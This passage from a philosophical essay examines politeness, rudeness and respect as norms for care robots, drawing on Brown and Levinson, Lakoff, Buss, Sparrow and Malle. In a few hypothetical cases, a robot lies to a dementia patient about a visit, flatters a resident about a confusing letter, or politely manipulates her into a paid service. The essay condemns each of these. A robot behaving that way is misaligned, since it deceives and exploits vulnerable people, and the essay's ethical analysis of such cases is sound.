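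These results are sensible, but the formula works less well when the robot meets a cleaner it also works with every day, who has no authority over it. Distance, power and imposition are all 1, the total is 3, and the robot says, "Move." The philosopher Amy Olberding, whom MacLachlan quotes, observes that people are more reliably courteous to their bosses than to store clerks, waitstaff or housekeepers. The formula may describe that habit accurately, but a hospital should not want its robot to copy it. One remedy is to score everyone's power at 4. The cleaner then gets the same request as Ana, and the visitor's total rises to 10, which still calls for negative politeness.

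The formula also works badly when the total is high. Suppose a senior doctor whom the robot has never met is talking to a patient's family. A distance of 5, a power of 5 and an imposition of 3 add up to 13, so the robot only hints, remarking that the corridor is narrow. The doctor may not realize that this is a request. People drop hints partly so that they can deny having asked for anything, but a robot has no pride to protect, and the staff need to know what it wants. Its designers would do better to leave out hints and have it ask or wait.

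The sum also leaves out urgency. If the cart holds a defibrillator, the robot should tell the doctor to move, whatever the total. Programmers would need a separate rule that skips the calculation in emergencies.

Simply adding the three scores may also not be right. With addition, asking someone to move a trolley rather than step aside raises the total by two points, whether that person is a stranger or a close colleague. But Lumer and Buschmeier (2023), in *Should robots be polite?*, cite studies in which power and distance affected politeness in different ways, and their effects also depended on factors such as mood and gender. A robot could use the sum as a first guess, but its designers would have to check it against what people on the ward find polite.

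People may not want a robot to make such calculations. Lumer and Buschmeier interviewed 17 German speakers, most of them students, first about politeness in general and then with a humanoid robot in the room. When the interviewees talked about people, 14 mentioned using politeness to achieve something, 10 mentioned showing respect and five mentioned sparing someone's feelings. Only one mentioned protecting the speaker's own image. They mostly expected the robot to use polite language that followed functional rules, without the social strategies that people use with each other. If that is typical, "please" and "excuse me" at the right moments may be most of the politeness a robot needs. But the sample was small, and the interviewees had not yet dealt with the robot when they described their expectations.

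### Lakoff's rules, in speech and in movement

The linguist Robin Lakoff (1973) proposed a simpler scheme in *The logic of politeness*. Speakers follow two basic rules, to be clear and to be polite, and usually put politeness first when the two conflict. Doing the same would be dangerous for a robot that hands out medication. "You may prefer not to take both of these" is more polite than "Don't take both of these", but a patient could misunderstand it.

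Lakoff broke politeness down into three rules:

1. Don't impose.
2. Give options.
3. Be friendly, in the sense of creating a feeling of equality.

Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues (2022), in *Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction*, argue that these rules suit robots better than face theory does. They point out that face theory relies on speech, whereas much human–robot interaction is nonverbal. They also find the theory hard to turn into design guidelines, and they think face involves too much emotion for relations between people and robots. Some of this is persuasive, especially the point about speech. But they add that the theory does not apply to the many robots that have no face, which confuses a physical face with face in the sense of public image. The face at risk is mainly the patient's, and it does not depend on what the robot looks like.

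To put the rules into practice, Kumar and colleagues programmed a robot arm to set a table and communicate through a screen. They gave it three levels of politeness. With none of the rules, the robot starts setting the table without asking. With only the "don't impose" rule, it first asks whether the person wants the table set now. With all three rules, it introduces itself, says it would be happy to set the table, and asks whether it should start now, in one minute or in two. They designed a similar task for a mobile robot that fetches the utensils from another room.

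Nobody speaks in this task, and much of the arm's politeness consists of not moving until the person agrees. The design also shows how easy it is to apply a rule too literally. If the person answers "no" at the middle level, the screen waits 60 seconds and shows the question again. Someone who doesn't want the table set might well find that an imposition.

Kumar and colleagues deliberately left out approach distance, angle and speed, but Lakoff's rules extend to these too. A robot in a corridor avoids imposing if it goes around two people who are talking instead of between them. It gives options if it slows down early and leaves space on both sides, so that someone coming the other way can choose where to pass. It treats people as equals if it waits its turn for the elevator. Some of this overlaps with the existing rules about personal space, but Lakoff's rules would give a reason for keeping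 those distances and would also apply where distance isn't involved, as with the elevator.

The rules can conflict, however. A robot that greets every nurse it passes is friendly but imposes on the busy ones. Offering three starting times gives options, but someone who only wants her dinner may find choosing a nuisance. Dimitrova-Galaczi reports the criticism that Lakoff did not explain how speakers decide which strategy to use. Brown and Levinson's formula does provide a way to decide, though it sometimes gives the wrong answer. A designer could combine the two, using Lakoff's rules to list what a robot might do and a rough score for distance and imposition to decide how much of it to do.

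### Is face the same everywhere?

Brown and Levinson claimed that people in every culture have both positive and negative face. Lim, in *Brown and Levinson's Politeness Framework and Studies on Politeness in the 1990s*, identifies this universality as the claim most critics dispute. The critics mainly object that the theory's typical speaker is an individualist who has a private territory to defend, works out how much a remark would intrude on someone else's, and picks a strategy accordingly.

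Much of the criticism comes from researchers who study Japanese and Chinese. The linguist Sachiko Ide and others argue that politeness in Japan is mainly a matter of *wakimae*, or discernment, which means recognizing each person's social position and using the forms it calls for. Speakers have little choice about this. Yoshiko Matsumoto gives the example of "Today is Saturday", which in Japanese has to end in one of several forms, such as *da*, *desu* or *degozaimasu*, each implying a different relationship between speaker and hearer. The speaker isn't requesting anything or criticizing anyone, so there is hardly any threat to face to soften, but she still has to choose the right form. A robot that relied on the formula would have trouble making that choice.

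The objection also applies outside East Asia. Onuigbo Nwoye found that among speakers of Igbo, a Nigerian language, the face that matters often belongs to the group. Psychologists make a related distinction between an independent self, which they consider typical of most Western cultures, and an interdependent self, which people understand through their connections to others. People who see themselves in the second way may care less about being left alone than about having their proper place.

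Defenders of the theory have two replies. The first is that face is universal only at an abstract level. Everyone wants standing with others, but cultures differ in what gives a person standing and what threatens it. This is plausible, but it makes the theory less useful, because a robot can't act on people's desire for standing until somebody has told it what gives or threatens standing in their culture.

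Strategy and discernment exist side by side in every language. English speakers, for example, have to decide whether to call someone "Doctor" or "Sam", and their choice signals a relationship. Gabriele Kasper, another linguist, holds that all languages have such forms but differ in how obligatory they are. Elizabeth de Kadt found both kinds of politeness in Zulu. Ide herself accepts that both are at work, and that their weight varies between cultures.

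This seems right, and it suggests how to build the robot. For the obligatory part, the robot would look up the correct form for a given relationship, as it would any other rule of grammar. For the rest, it could weigh distance, power and imposition using values learned locally. The obligatory part may matter more in Tokyo and the rest more in Toronto, but a robot would need both in either city. It would also have to know people's roles, since it can't choose the right form for a head nurse if it takes her for a visitor.

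Later theories try to do without the individualist picture. Helen Spencer-Oatey's account, which Lumer and Buschmeier summarize, includes group identity and relationships in a person's face, and adds people's social rights and goals to what politeness protects. This helps with cases such as a robot that jumps the line for an elevator. The robot expresses no opinion of the people waiting, but it denies them a turn they were entitled to expect. Haugh and Kádár (2013), in *Understandings of Politeness*, place Lakoff's and Brown and Levinson's theories in the "first wave" of politeness research. Brown (2017), in *Politeness and impoliteness*, describes a shift since then toward studying how people negotiate politeness as they interact. This view is probably closer to what happens between people, but politeness that is negotiated is harder to write down in advance for a robot.

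### Three accounts of rudeness

A robot also has to recognize rudeness, both to avoid it and to interpret what people do around it. MacLachlan compares three accounts.

On the first, which she calls the Faux Pas account, being rude is just breaking a social convention. The origins of two words fit this view: "rude" comes from a Latin word for unrefined, and "boor" from Dutch and German words for a peasant. If rudeness were only this, the worst it could do would be to mark someone as an outsider.

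According to the Disrespect account, conduct is rude only if it is disrespectful or reflects bad moral principles. MacLachlan attributes versions of this account to Stohr, Olberding and Sarah Buss, who holds that politeness expresses respect.

The third account comes from the philosopher Emrys Westacott, and MacLachlan calls it the Counterfactual account. An act is rude if it meets two conditions:

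1. It violates a social convention.
2. If the violation were deliberate, it would indicate a lack of concern for another person's feelings.

MacLachlan's examples show the differences. One dinner guest picks up the wrong fork, another arrives drunk and disrupts the meal, and someone else refuses, in protest, to shake hands with a person whose conduct is morally repugnant.

| Case | Faux Pas | Disrespect | Counterfactual |
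|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fork | Rude | Not rude | Not rude |
| Drunken guest | Rude | Rude | Rude |
| Justified protest | Rude | Not rude | Rude, but justified |

The fork example is a problem for the Faux Pas account. The guest has broken a convention, but this hurts hardly anyone, and calling him rude would penalize people for growing up somewhere else. Under Westacott's definition, he isn't rude even if he picked up the wrong fork on purpose, unless his companions feel unusually strongly about it.

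The drunken guest is rude on all three accounts, but the Faux Pas account misses what is wrong with his behavior. If rudeness is only a breach of convention, he commits the same kind of offense as someone who misuses a fork. The other two accounts explain why everyone else at the table would mind his behavior more.

The protest is the hardest case for the Disrespect account. The account's supporters can reply that a justified refusal to shake hands reflects good principles and is therefore not rude. MacLachlan objects that the refusal works as a protest because it is rude, and that it would lose much of its point if the other person did not take it that way. She also doubts that such rudeness is always disrespectful. She cites the philosopher Macalester Bell, who argues that Frederick Douglass's contempt for defenders of slavery helped put them in a position to see why they should change.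 Under Westacott's definition, the protester is rude whether or not her rudeness is justified.

MacLachlan's case for Westacott's definition is strong, but a robot can use a definition only if it can tell whether the definition's conditions are met. The Faux Pas account is the easiest to apply, because a robot would need only a list of local conventions and a way to recognize when someone breaks one. Malle and colleagues want to collect roughly this information from communities. But with this information alone, a robot would treat the fork and the drunken disruption as the same kind of mistake. Knowing how strongly people demand each convention would help only in part, because people can strongly demand a convention without being hurt when someone breaks it. Most communities strongly forbid tax evasion, for example, but few people would call it rude.

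The Disrespect account is the hardest for a robot to follow. To apply it to other people, the robot would have to judge their principles from their actions, which people often get wrong themselves. To apply it to itself, the robot would have to know whether its own conduct could show disrespect, and it is doubtful that it could if the robot has no attitudes toward anyone.

Westacott's definition avoids the second difficulty because it doesn't depend on what the agent intended. Suppose a robot fails to detect that a patient is speaking and drives off in the middle of her sentence. The robot was still rude by this definition, because a nurse who did the same thing on purpose would have shown a lack of concern for the patient's feelings. Programmers could gather the information the robot needs by adding a question to the surveys Malle's group already uses, asking how people would feel if someone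 deliberately broke a given norm toward them.

The robot would still have trouble with protests. It could recognize that turning one's back on a speaker is rude, but it would need moral and political judgment to tell whether the speaker deserved it. A care robot has little reason to protest, but it needs to avoid learning the wrong lesson when people do. If it sees half a room turn their backs on a speaker, it should not conclude that audiences in that town usually behave this way.

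Westacott's first condition raises a problem specific to robots. An act is rude only if it violates a convention, and people have not yet settled many conventions for robots. For example, a person who waited silently behind someone for a minute would be rude. People may extend that convention to robots, or they may decide that a waiting robot is no more offensive than a parked cart. Until they do, the robot has no convention to follow, and its programmers will have to choose how long it may wait before it speaks.

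## What respect adds, and whether a robot can show it

A robot can follow every local convention of politeness, do no harm, and still treat someone badly. Suppose a care robot falsely tells a patient with dementia that her son will visit this afternoon, because she eats more when she expects him. The robot speaks kindly, she enjoys her lunch, and by evening she has forgotten what it told her. She is no worse off than if the robot had said nothing, and it would be odd to call the robot rude. Yet many people would say that the robot, or whoever programmed it, failed to respect her.

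### Two kinds of respect

Philosophers often start from Stephen Darwall's 1977 distinction between recognition respect and appraisal respect. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) describes recognition respect as a disposition to give something its proper weight when deciding what to do, and to act accordingly. A boxer can have this kind of respect for his opponent's left hook. Respecting someone as a person means taking into account that she is a person whenever one's actions might affect her.

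Appraisal respect is closer to admiration. Pelser (2023) explains that all persons deserve recognition respect because they have equal moral worth, whereas the appraisal respect they deserve depends on their excellences. Hospital staff may admire a patient who is a celebrated surgeon more than one who is a convicted fraudster, but they should knock before entering either patient's room.

Only recognition respect could serve as a basic norm for a robot. Admiration is a judgment that nobody can form on instruction, so a norm cannot require it. A robot told to admire everyone would have to misjudge some people or pretend. In a hospital, it would also know too little to judge most of the people it passes, because they are strangers. And because people earn admiration, a community can decide that someone has lost it. Malle worried that robots would learn ruthlessness toward outsiders. Someone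 teaching a robot to be ruthless could claim that the outsiders had done nothing to deserve respect, but that would not justify denying them recognition respect, because nobody has to earn it.

Recognition respect can also apply to roles. A medication robot should follow a nurse's instructions about pills over a visitor's, because her role gives her authority over pills. That authority doesn't make her a better person or entitle her to use the elevator first. A robot therefore has to know what a role entitles someone to, or it will treat a person with authority over one matter as higher-ranking in everything.

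Mordacci, in *A Short History and Theory of Respect*, would replace Darwall's distinction with one between hierarchical and egalitarian respect. He argues that the hierarchical notion is the fundamental one, and that the egalitarian notion came mainly from the Enlightenment, particularly from Kant. A robot that learned what "respect" means from how people use the word would therefore probably learn a good deal about deferring to elders and bosses, and designers who want it to respect everyone equally will have to specify that.

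### Buss's argument that rudeness fails to respect

Many philosophers assume that moral duty is one thing and politeness another. The philosopher Sarah Buss disagrees. As Buss (1999), in *Appearing Respectful*, sees it, courtesy is part of what people morally owe each other. Her case rests on four premises:

1. Every person has dignity, a value that comes from what she is and not from what she has done.
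2. To treat a person with respect is to acknowledge her dignity, and to do so because she has it.
3. Leaving her free to pursue her goals is not enough. One must also let her know that she is worth this consideration.
4. The conventions of politeness are the only means people have of letting each other know this.

If all four are true, anyone who is rude to a person fails to treat her with respect, even if he never gets in her way. In Buss's terms, someone acknowledges a person "indirectly" by adapting his plans to her interests, and "directly" by expressing that she is worth doing this for. A robot that brought a patient everything on time and never blocked her path, but never greeted or thanked her, would acknowledge her only indirectly.

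Buss uses a remark by David Hume to develop the idea that manners express something. A Spanish host, Hume wrote, leaves his house before his guest, to signify that he leaves the guest master of everything in it. In other countries the host goes out last, as a mark of deference. These opposite customs convey the same message. Hume listed such courtesies among the things people find immediately agreeable, but Buss points out that the guest is pleased only because he understands what the gesture means. A Spaniard visiting one of the other countries might take offense at a perfectly polite host.

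The third premise is the most controversial, and Buss doubts that anyone could prove it. She asks readers to imagine a community in which everyone obeys Kant's moral law and trusts everyone else to do so. One member could still stare into the distance or examine her fingernails whenever someone tried to talk to her. Buss thinks this would be a failure of respect, because it implies that the other person's feelings and point of view don't matter. The example won't convince someone who regards such behavior as merely unpleasant, since the dispute is about whether it is more than that.

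Her comparison with expertise is more persuasive. In it, a researcher reads everything an expert has written, but when they meet he interrupts her and rolls his eyes at her comments. He has relied on her expertise without adequately acknowledging it. If expertise calls for acknowledgment as well as use, it is reasonable to think that dignity does too.

One objection to the fourth premise is that it is too strong, since people could tell each other "You are worthy of respect" and drop the pleasantries. Buss replies that the phrase would then serve the same purpose as "please" and "thank you". Someone at dinner would say, "Pass the salt, you are worthy of respect", and this would be a new way of being polite. The reply answers the objection, but it makes the premise nearly true by definition, because anything that directly acknowledges a person counts as politeness. The argument therefore supports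 having some shared set of signs, but not any particular set.

If Buss is right, Malle's list is partly redundant, since a robot that fully respected people would have to be polite to them. Listing politeness separately may still be useful, because designers who thought of respect only as leaving people alone would probably forget politeness.

Her argument also gives a robot grounds to reject some of what a community teaches. Buss describes a code in India under which Brahmins subjected so-called Untouchables to ritual insults. When addressing Brahmins, Untouchables could not say "I" and had to call themselves something like "your humble dog". Although local standards counted this code as polite, Buss calls it bad manners, because the purpose of manners is to acknowledge people's dignity and the code denied that some people had any. She doesn't object to hierarchy as such, and accepts that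 students may defer to teachers in ways that teachers need not return.

If a robot had only a norm of politeness and learned its etiquette from such a community, it would learn to humiliate people. A norm of respect would give it a reason not to, provided it could recognize humiliation. Recognizing humiliation can be hard even for people. Buss notes that people disagree about a code that has men hold doors for women but not the reverse. Some think the code implies that women are inferior. Others think it expresses respect for women but rests on false beliefs about how they differ from men.

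### Foot, Kant and two other views of manners

The philosopher Philippa Foot held that morality concerns a person's reasons as well as his acts, whereas law and etiquette "require only that certain things are done or left undone". If so, someone who thanks his host reluctantly has done everything etiquette requires. This challenges the link between politeness and respect, because Buss's second premise includes the reason for acting.

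Buss accepts that manners are about appearances, but argues that appearing to respect people is essential to really respecting them. She points out that we would call someone a hypocrite if he treated a person courteously and then plotted her murder. That charge makes sense only if his courtesy expressed respect for her. The example shows that politeness has moral meaning, but it doesn't refute Foot's point, because politeness may be necessary for respect but cannot be sufficient. Foot's point is convenient in the case of robots, since a machine can comply fully with a code that applies regardless of its reasons.

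Kant supports Buss only in part. He considered mocking people's faults to deprive them of respect a severe violation of duty, but he also wrote that he was not bound to show others "positive reverence". A robot that followed Kant on both points would never ridicule a patient, but it would have no duty to greet her.

Kant's negative duty not to insult people may require much of what Buss wants, but only where conventions for showing respect exist. Eidelson (2023) explains in *The Etiquette of Equality* that when a community has a standard sign of respect, leaving it out usually conveys disrespect. Bright clothes are disrespectful at a typical American funeral, for example, only because people there wear dark clothes to show respect for the mourners. In a building where everyone greets everyone, the duty not to insult people may likewise require a greeting.

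In *The Virtue of Civility*, the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun (2000) treats civility as a basic virtue of social life. As Love (2017) summarizes her account in *Civility*, to be civil is to display respect, tolerance or considerateness through signs that one's society associates with them. Her account lets manners express a wider range of attitudes than Buss's does, so it fits some cases better. For example, a robot that lowers its volume at night is being considerate, but it would be a stretch to say that it is making a statement about anyone's dignity.

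Love objects that Calhoun makes civility distinct from other virtues by sacrificing its moral significance. Love would define civility as disputing ideas in ways that respect the intrinsic worth of the people who hold them. That definition is too narrow for a robot, which rarely has to dispute anything, but the objection is serious when applied to machines. A robot can produce all the right signs of respect, tolerance and consideration, and it is fair to ask what they are worth if it has none of these attitudes.

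Early Confucian philosophers gave manners a more central place than any of these writers. Olberding (2015) explains in *It's Not Them, It's You* that they made *li* a defining feature of virtue. The word covers the local rules of conduct for funerals, court life, meals, greetings and gifts, as well as the values behind them. Western philosophers from Aristotle to Hume also took manners seriously. Olberding traces the later neglect partly to Lord Chesterfield's letters to his son, published in 1774, which made politeness look like a tool for getting ahead.

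From a Confucian point of view, observing *li* is already part of being good, so Buss may not need to show that a greeting expresses some further moral attitude. Confucian accounts also recommend humility toward shared practice, which they regard as the accumulated wisdom of many generations. That humility would support Malle's plan to let robots learn from communities, but it gives a robot less reason to resist a code like the one Buss describes. Olberding accepts that individual judgment can help people revise harmful practices, but she thinks they should use it with great caution.

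Practicing routine courtesies can also instill the attitudes they express, according to Eidelson, who credits Olberding with developing the point. A robot presumably doesn't become more respectful by saying "good morning" a thousand times, so its courtesy could improve only the character of the people around it.

### Polite without respect, respectful without politeness

A robot can be courteous while manipulating someone. A care-home robot might address a resident by her title, wait for her to finish speaking, and thank her for her time, yet talk her into a paid service that earns money for its manufacturer without telling her that the home offers the same thing for free. Buss says that courtesy becomes empty when the victim can see that the other person is harming her. If she can't see it, the courtesy keeps its usual meaning and may convince her that the other person cares about her interests.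 The robot's good manners would then make matters worse, because rudeness would at least have put her on guard.

A robot's flattery can be disrespectful even when it isn't meant to get anyone's money. Suppose a resident shows a robot a letter she has written to her landlord and asks whether it is clear. The letter is confusing, but the robot says it is excellent. This satisfies her wish for approval, which Brown and Levinson would count as positive politeness. But she asked so that she could decide whether to rewrite the letter, and the robot has in effect made that decision for her. It has given her fake appraisal respect in place of recognition respect. Honest criticism would not have insulted her, since Buss holds that one can value a person without valuing her opinions. The robot could have told her politely which paragraph was confusing.

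A robot that sees a patient about to step on a wet floor and shouts "Stop!" shows respect without politeness. Buss accepts that saving someone's life can require rudeness, and says that acknowledging people indirectly usually matters more than acknowledging them directly when one can't do both. But she concludes that a rude rescuer has failed to treat the person with respect, even though he did the right thing.

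That conclusion is hard to accept, and a footnote in Buss's paper gives a counterexample from the philosopher Julia Driver. Bob, a master criminal, wants young men to stop admiring him, so he asks people to treat him disrespectfully. Driver suggests that people who comply are treating him with respect. Buss disagrees, but Driver seems to be right, because Buss herself traces a person's dignity to her ability to set her own goals, and Bob has set one. Similarly, the patient presumably wants to stay on her feet, and a robot that puts this ahead of her momentary annoyance gives her the weight she deserves. She might not even call the shout rude, since most people accept shouting in an emergency.

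### The case that robots cannot respect anyone

For Buss, treating a person with respect includes treating her that way because she has dignity. A machine without attitudes might not act for that reason, or for any reason of its own. If so, the robot in the last three cases could at best behave as a respectful person would.

*In the hands of machines* (2006), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow and the aged-care consultant Linda Sparrow, concludes from this that putting robots in roles where older people need care and companionship expresses "a gross lack of respect" for them. The Sparrows give three main reasons.

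People can get recognition, as well as the result they wanted, when someone else acts on their wishes. A woman who tells a cleaner where she wants her armchair exercises a little control over her life. It feels like control partly because another human being has given her wish moral weight. If a robot moves the chair, she gets what she wanted but not that recognition.

They also argue that care sometimes depends on shared frailty. A friend's suffering may move us to tears, and the tears are appropriate because we too can suffer and die. A machine that cannot suffer or die can only imitate this response.

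Their last reason is deception. A lonely man who feels loved by a robot is mistaken, and his happiness depends on the mistake. Most people want to have friends, not just to believe they have them. Whoever gives him the robot to make him feel loved is manipulating him, even if the aim is his happiness, and so violates the Kantian duty to treat people as ends in themselves.

The argument from deception is strong against a robot sold as a friend, but much weaker against one that fetches water. A patient can know that a machine is bringing her a glass and still be glad to have it. Sparrow and Sparrow accept that robots could usefully carry trays and help lift patients, as long as patients don't lose human contact. They doubt that patients would keep that contact, because care homes are under pressure to cut staff and cleaners are sometimes the only people a resident talks to. This prediction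 about how managers will behave could be right even if robots were capable of respect.

Some of their other doubts were about the clumsy robots of 2006. *Robots in aged care* (Sparrow, 2015) avoids relying on those limits by supposing that the engineers had succeeded. In his story, robots run a windowless nursing home, and no one but the residents has been inside for five years. The robots wash, feed and move the residents and chat with them, and the residents laugh and seem happy.

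Sparrow calls this a dystopia because the residents lack recognition and respect, two goods that he thinks belong to any good life. He distinguishes them differently from Darwall. Recognition, for Sparrow, means social relations that acknowledge someone as a particular person and a valued member of a community. Respect means relations in which her ends count as much as anyone else's. An insult violates recognition, and an assault violates respect. The pair is close to Buss's direct and indirect acknowledgment. Sparrow argues that machines can provide neither, because they have no inner life and do not share the vulnerability these relations depend on. He thinks even a resident with severe dementia, who can't tell the difference, is worse off without them.

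The story is disturbing, but it may support a weaker conclusion than the one Sparrow draws. Its worst feature is that no person ever visits. If the same robots did the same work in a home full of visitors, nurses and neighbors, few readers would call it a dystopia, because the residents would get recognition and respect from people while the robots did the lifting. The story therefore shows that robots should not be a person's only company, but it leaves open whether a robot can treat someone with respect when other people are around.

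### Three replies to the skeptics

One reply is that respect can be a pattern of treatment, regardless of what goes on inside the robot. *Respectful Things* (2026), which is about smart devices, takes a modest version of this position. It assumes only that machines should treat people like people, and leaves aside whether people should treat machines the same way.

Darwall's definition gives this reply some support. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* quotes his later remark that respect, so defined, requires only that one adequately register a fact about someone, such as that she is a person. A robot can detect people and give them more weight than furniture in its plans. *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* goes further and summarizes recognition respect as changing one's behavior in consideration of some fact about a situation. That summary is too broad, because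 it covers an elevator door that reopens when someone blocks it, and nobody would say that the door respects that person.

A better version would require the pattern to hold across many situations, including those where respect is inconvenient or nobody is watching. A robot that asks before touching patients only when a nurse is present doesn't meet this requirement. Engineers can test for such a pattern, but not for an inner attitude. Humphries (2021), in *The Social-Relational View of Recognition Respect*, argues that some kinds of treatment are inconsistent with respecting people as agents. If so, the right pattern is necessary for respect. But a robot with that pattern would still lack the motive that Buss requires, so it would be more accurate to say that it treats people respectfully than that it respects them.

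Another reply is that people can show respect through the robots they deploy. A hospital shows its respect for wheelchair users by installing a ramp, and nobody asks whether the ramp itself respects them. Sparrow allows for something similar in a footnote. Some people may prefer a robot to a human carer, for instance because they are embarrassed to have another person bathe them. He writes that the people who honor this choice provide the respect.

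This reply assigns responsibility correctly, but a robot can convey disrespect as easily as respect. If a care home brings in robots to avoid paying anyone to talk to the residents, the robots convey disrespect, however politely they speak. Sparrow also argues that people lose recognition even when they choose robots freely, and that engineers' design choices shape the options available to them. Whether a robot conveys respect therefore depends on the decisions behind it, and residents rarely see how those decisions are made.

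The remaining reply is that conventional signs keep their meaning whoever makes them. Eidelson recalls Martin Luther King Jr.'s complaint that white people in the segregated South refused to address Black women as "Mrs." Suppose a hospital robot calls most patients "Mr." or "Mrs." but, because of a pattern in its training data, calls Black patients by their first names. Those patients have good reason to feel insulted even though the robot has no contempt for anyone, because the meaning comes from the convention and its history rather than the robot's intentions.

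It is less clear that polite signs from a robot have full value. A recorded apology for a long wait on the phone comforts hardly anyone. Buss's remark about empty gestures seems to apply here, since the words don't mean what they normally would. Robots may therefore be better at conveying disrespect than respect. People can suspect that someone chose to leave out a courtesy or didn't care enough to include it, but they know that a robot makes no effort when it is polite.

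But Eidelson says people need signs of respect both to support their self-respect and to assure them that others will treat them decently. King described Black people as living "constantly at tiptoe stance", because without that assurance they never knew what to expect. A robot's "excuse me" probably does little for anyone's self-respect, but it can provide assurance if the robot always stops and waits after saying it. A patient with a walker can then rely on the phrase as a sign that she can take her time.

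None of this settles whether a machine could ever have an attitude of respect. Sparrow and Sparrow think it highly unlikely, though they say there would be nothing wrong with relationships with robots that had real emotions. Malle's proposal does not depend on the answer. Norms in his sense govern actions, and an attitude is not an action, so a built-in norm of respect can only require respectful conduct.

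### What respect requires in conduct

Programmers can turn respectful conduct into four narrower rules. A robot should ask for consent, not deceive people, guard their privacy and accept a refusal. It can follow each rule without having any attitude toward anyone.

**Asking for consent.** In medical ethics, respect for autonomy means that people decide which treatment to receive. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) prefers the broader principle of "respect for persons" and applies it to AI systems. For a care robot, the simplest application is to ask before touching someone. Buss notes that asking permission acknowledges a person directly, by showing regard for her, and indirectly, by letting her answer decide what happens. The robot that steadies patients could say, "May I take your arm?" and wait for an answer. Asking helps justify the small risk of a bruise, as long as the patient knows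 about it.

One person's consent is not always enough. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* also calls for collective consent and community vetting where systems affect shared interests. In a room with two beds, a patient may welcome a robot whose camera also films her neighbor. The hospital has to ask both patients, and if they disagree, it may have to send the robot in with its camera off.

Respect requires a robot not to deceive people. The robot that invented a visit from the patient's son did wrong because it got her to eat by giving her a false belief, when it could have offered her a different meal or sat with her while she ate. The rule also covers false beliefs about the robot. A robot should not claim to have missed someone, and if a resident asks whether it loves her, it should answer truthfully and gently.

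Set phrases are harder to judge. The robot arm that Kumar and colleagues programmed says it would be happy to set the table. Most people would hear this as a formula, as they would from a receptionist, and not be misled, but a person with dementia might take it literally. Sparrow and Sparrow add that people can respond to a robot as if it cared about them without consciously believing that it does. A sensible test is whether the person would object if she understood what was going on. If so, the robot should use plainer words, such as "I can set the table now."

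Respect adds most to the other two norms in matters of privacy. Suppose a robot records a patient's phone call to her sister, a technician listens to it, and neither woman ever finds out. This may leave the women no worse off. It may not be bad manners either, because Miss Manners says that in manners "the only recognized act is one that has been witnessed". Listening to the call is still disrespectful, because the technician has ignored the patient's claim to decide who hears her. Sparrow likewise holds that a lack of respect denies a person's moral worth whether or not she knows about it.

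Care robots make it difficult to protect privacy because they need sensors to work. Sparrow and Sparrow suggest that some people might prefer an occasional visit from a robot to permanent cameras in their living rooms. That could be true, but a robot that records everything it sees is also a camera. A stricter rule would have the robot use only the information it needs for its task and delete the rest. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* says that people should also be able to opt out of having their data in any model, which matters if a manufacturer trains its next robot on recordings from patients' rooms.

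A robot's question is a request for consent only if the patient can say no. If she does, the robot should stop and not wear her down by repeating the question. Patients can also refuse without words. If a patient who no longer speaks pulls her arm away from the robot's grip, the robot should let go as soon as it can without causing a fall.

If a patient refuses her pills, the robot should not hide them in her food. It can tell a nurse, who may find out that the pills make the patient sick. This respects the patient's decision for the moment and leaves the medical question to someone who can discuss it with her. The patient should also know that the robot will tell the nurse, or she may think that what she says to it is confidential.

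People must also be able to refuse the robot altogether. Sparrow and Sparrow wrote that one should not ask older people whether they would prefer a robot to no care at all, because that misrepresents the choice. The alternatives might include more expensive human care, or human care for fewer hours. A robot can follow a rule to leave when told, but it can't make sure anyone else comes. If a patient sends the robot away and then waits three hours for help getting to the bathroom, she will probably accept the robot next time, and the hospital should not treat that as consent.

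## Why social interaction is said to depend on these norms

Malle (2015) gave one reason for building politeness and respect into robots: without them, he wrote, social interactions "could not succeed". He attached this reason only to those two norms, not to harm prevention, and the essay contains no argument for it. The claim could mean any of the following:

1. Without politeness and respect, nothing that people do together would count as social interaction.
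2. People could begin to interact, but their interactions would break down.
3. Interactions would continue but go worse, for instance by becoming slower or more unpleasant.

If social interactions would break down without these norms, a rude robot is useless even if it lifts patients well. But if interactions would only go worse, a rude robot may still be worth having, and its designers can weigh politeness against other aims such as speed and cost.

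### What it takes for an interaction to succeed

Politeness and respect don't seem to define social interaction the way the rules of chess define chess. Two people who ignore the rules of chess aren't playing chess, but neighbors who shout insults over a fence are still interacting, and the insults only offend because both of them know the local conventions. Malle's wording also suggests that he didn't mean these norms define interaction, since an interaction has to take place before it can fail.

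Success is harder to define. In the Robohub article, Malle wanted interactions between people and robots to be "safe, effective, and satisfying for the human". If an interaction has to be satisfying to succeed, a rude robot fails almost by definition, and the claim is true but not very informative. The claim is more interesting if success means that people achieve a shared goal, such as getting a patient out of bed.

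The same article offers a partial argument. Norms help people know what to do, predict what will happen and coordinate who does what. Malle called these functions indispensable for early nomadic groups, who needed norms for living in small spaces, hunting together, sharing food and migrating. When people settled down about 12,000 years ago, they needed more norms, for example about land, tools and new roles such as king and carpenter.

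This is a good argument for having norms, but not for having politeness and respect in particular. Malle's historical examples include neither. A nurse and a robot could coordinate a lift without any courtesy by following a rule that the nurse always takes the patient's left side. Hume observed in *Of Political Society* that people can't even pass each other on the road without rules. In his day, light vehicles gave way to heavy ones and empty ones to loaded ones. These rules were convenient, but any rule that everyone knew would have prevented collisions, including a disrespectful one that gave the road to the richer traveler.

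Some rules of politeness coordinate people. Hume pointed out in *Of Qualities immediately agreeable to Others* that most people want their turn to speak and resent anyone who talks so much that they don't get one. If nobody took turns, conversation would break down, because people can't follow each other while they are all talking. But "please" and "thank you" do little to coordinate people, so they need a different justification.

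### Contempt as a cause of conflict

In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave a reason to expect social interaction to break down. He thought people would fight if no power kept them in check, and he named three causes: competition, distrust and glory. People who fight for glory fight over trifles such as "a word, a smile, a different opinion", or any other sign that someone undervalues them. Hobbes thought that each person wants his companions to value him as highly as he values himself, and that if they don't, he tries to force them to, as far as he dares.

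Hobbes also listed "laws of nature", by which he meant rules that reason recommends to anyone who wants peace. Three of them cover much of what Malle calls politeness and respect:

- People should accommodate themselves to others. Hobbes compared someone who insists on keeping things that he doesn't need and others do to a stone so irregular that it takes up more room than it fills. Builders throw such a stone away.
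- Nobody should show hatred or contempt, whether in words, actions, facial expressions or gestures, because most people would rather risk their lives than go without revenge.
- Everyone should acknowledge other people as equals by nature.

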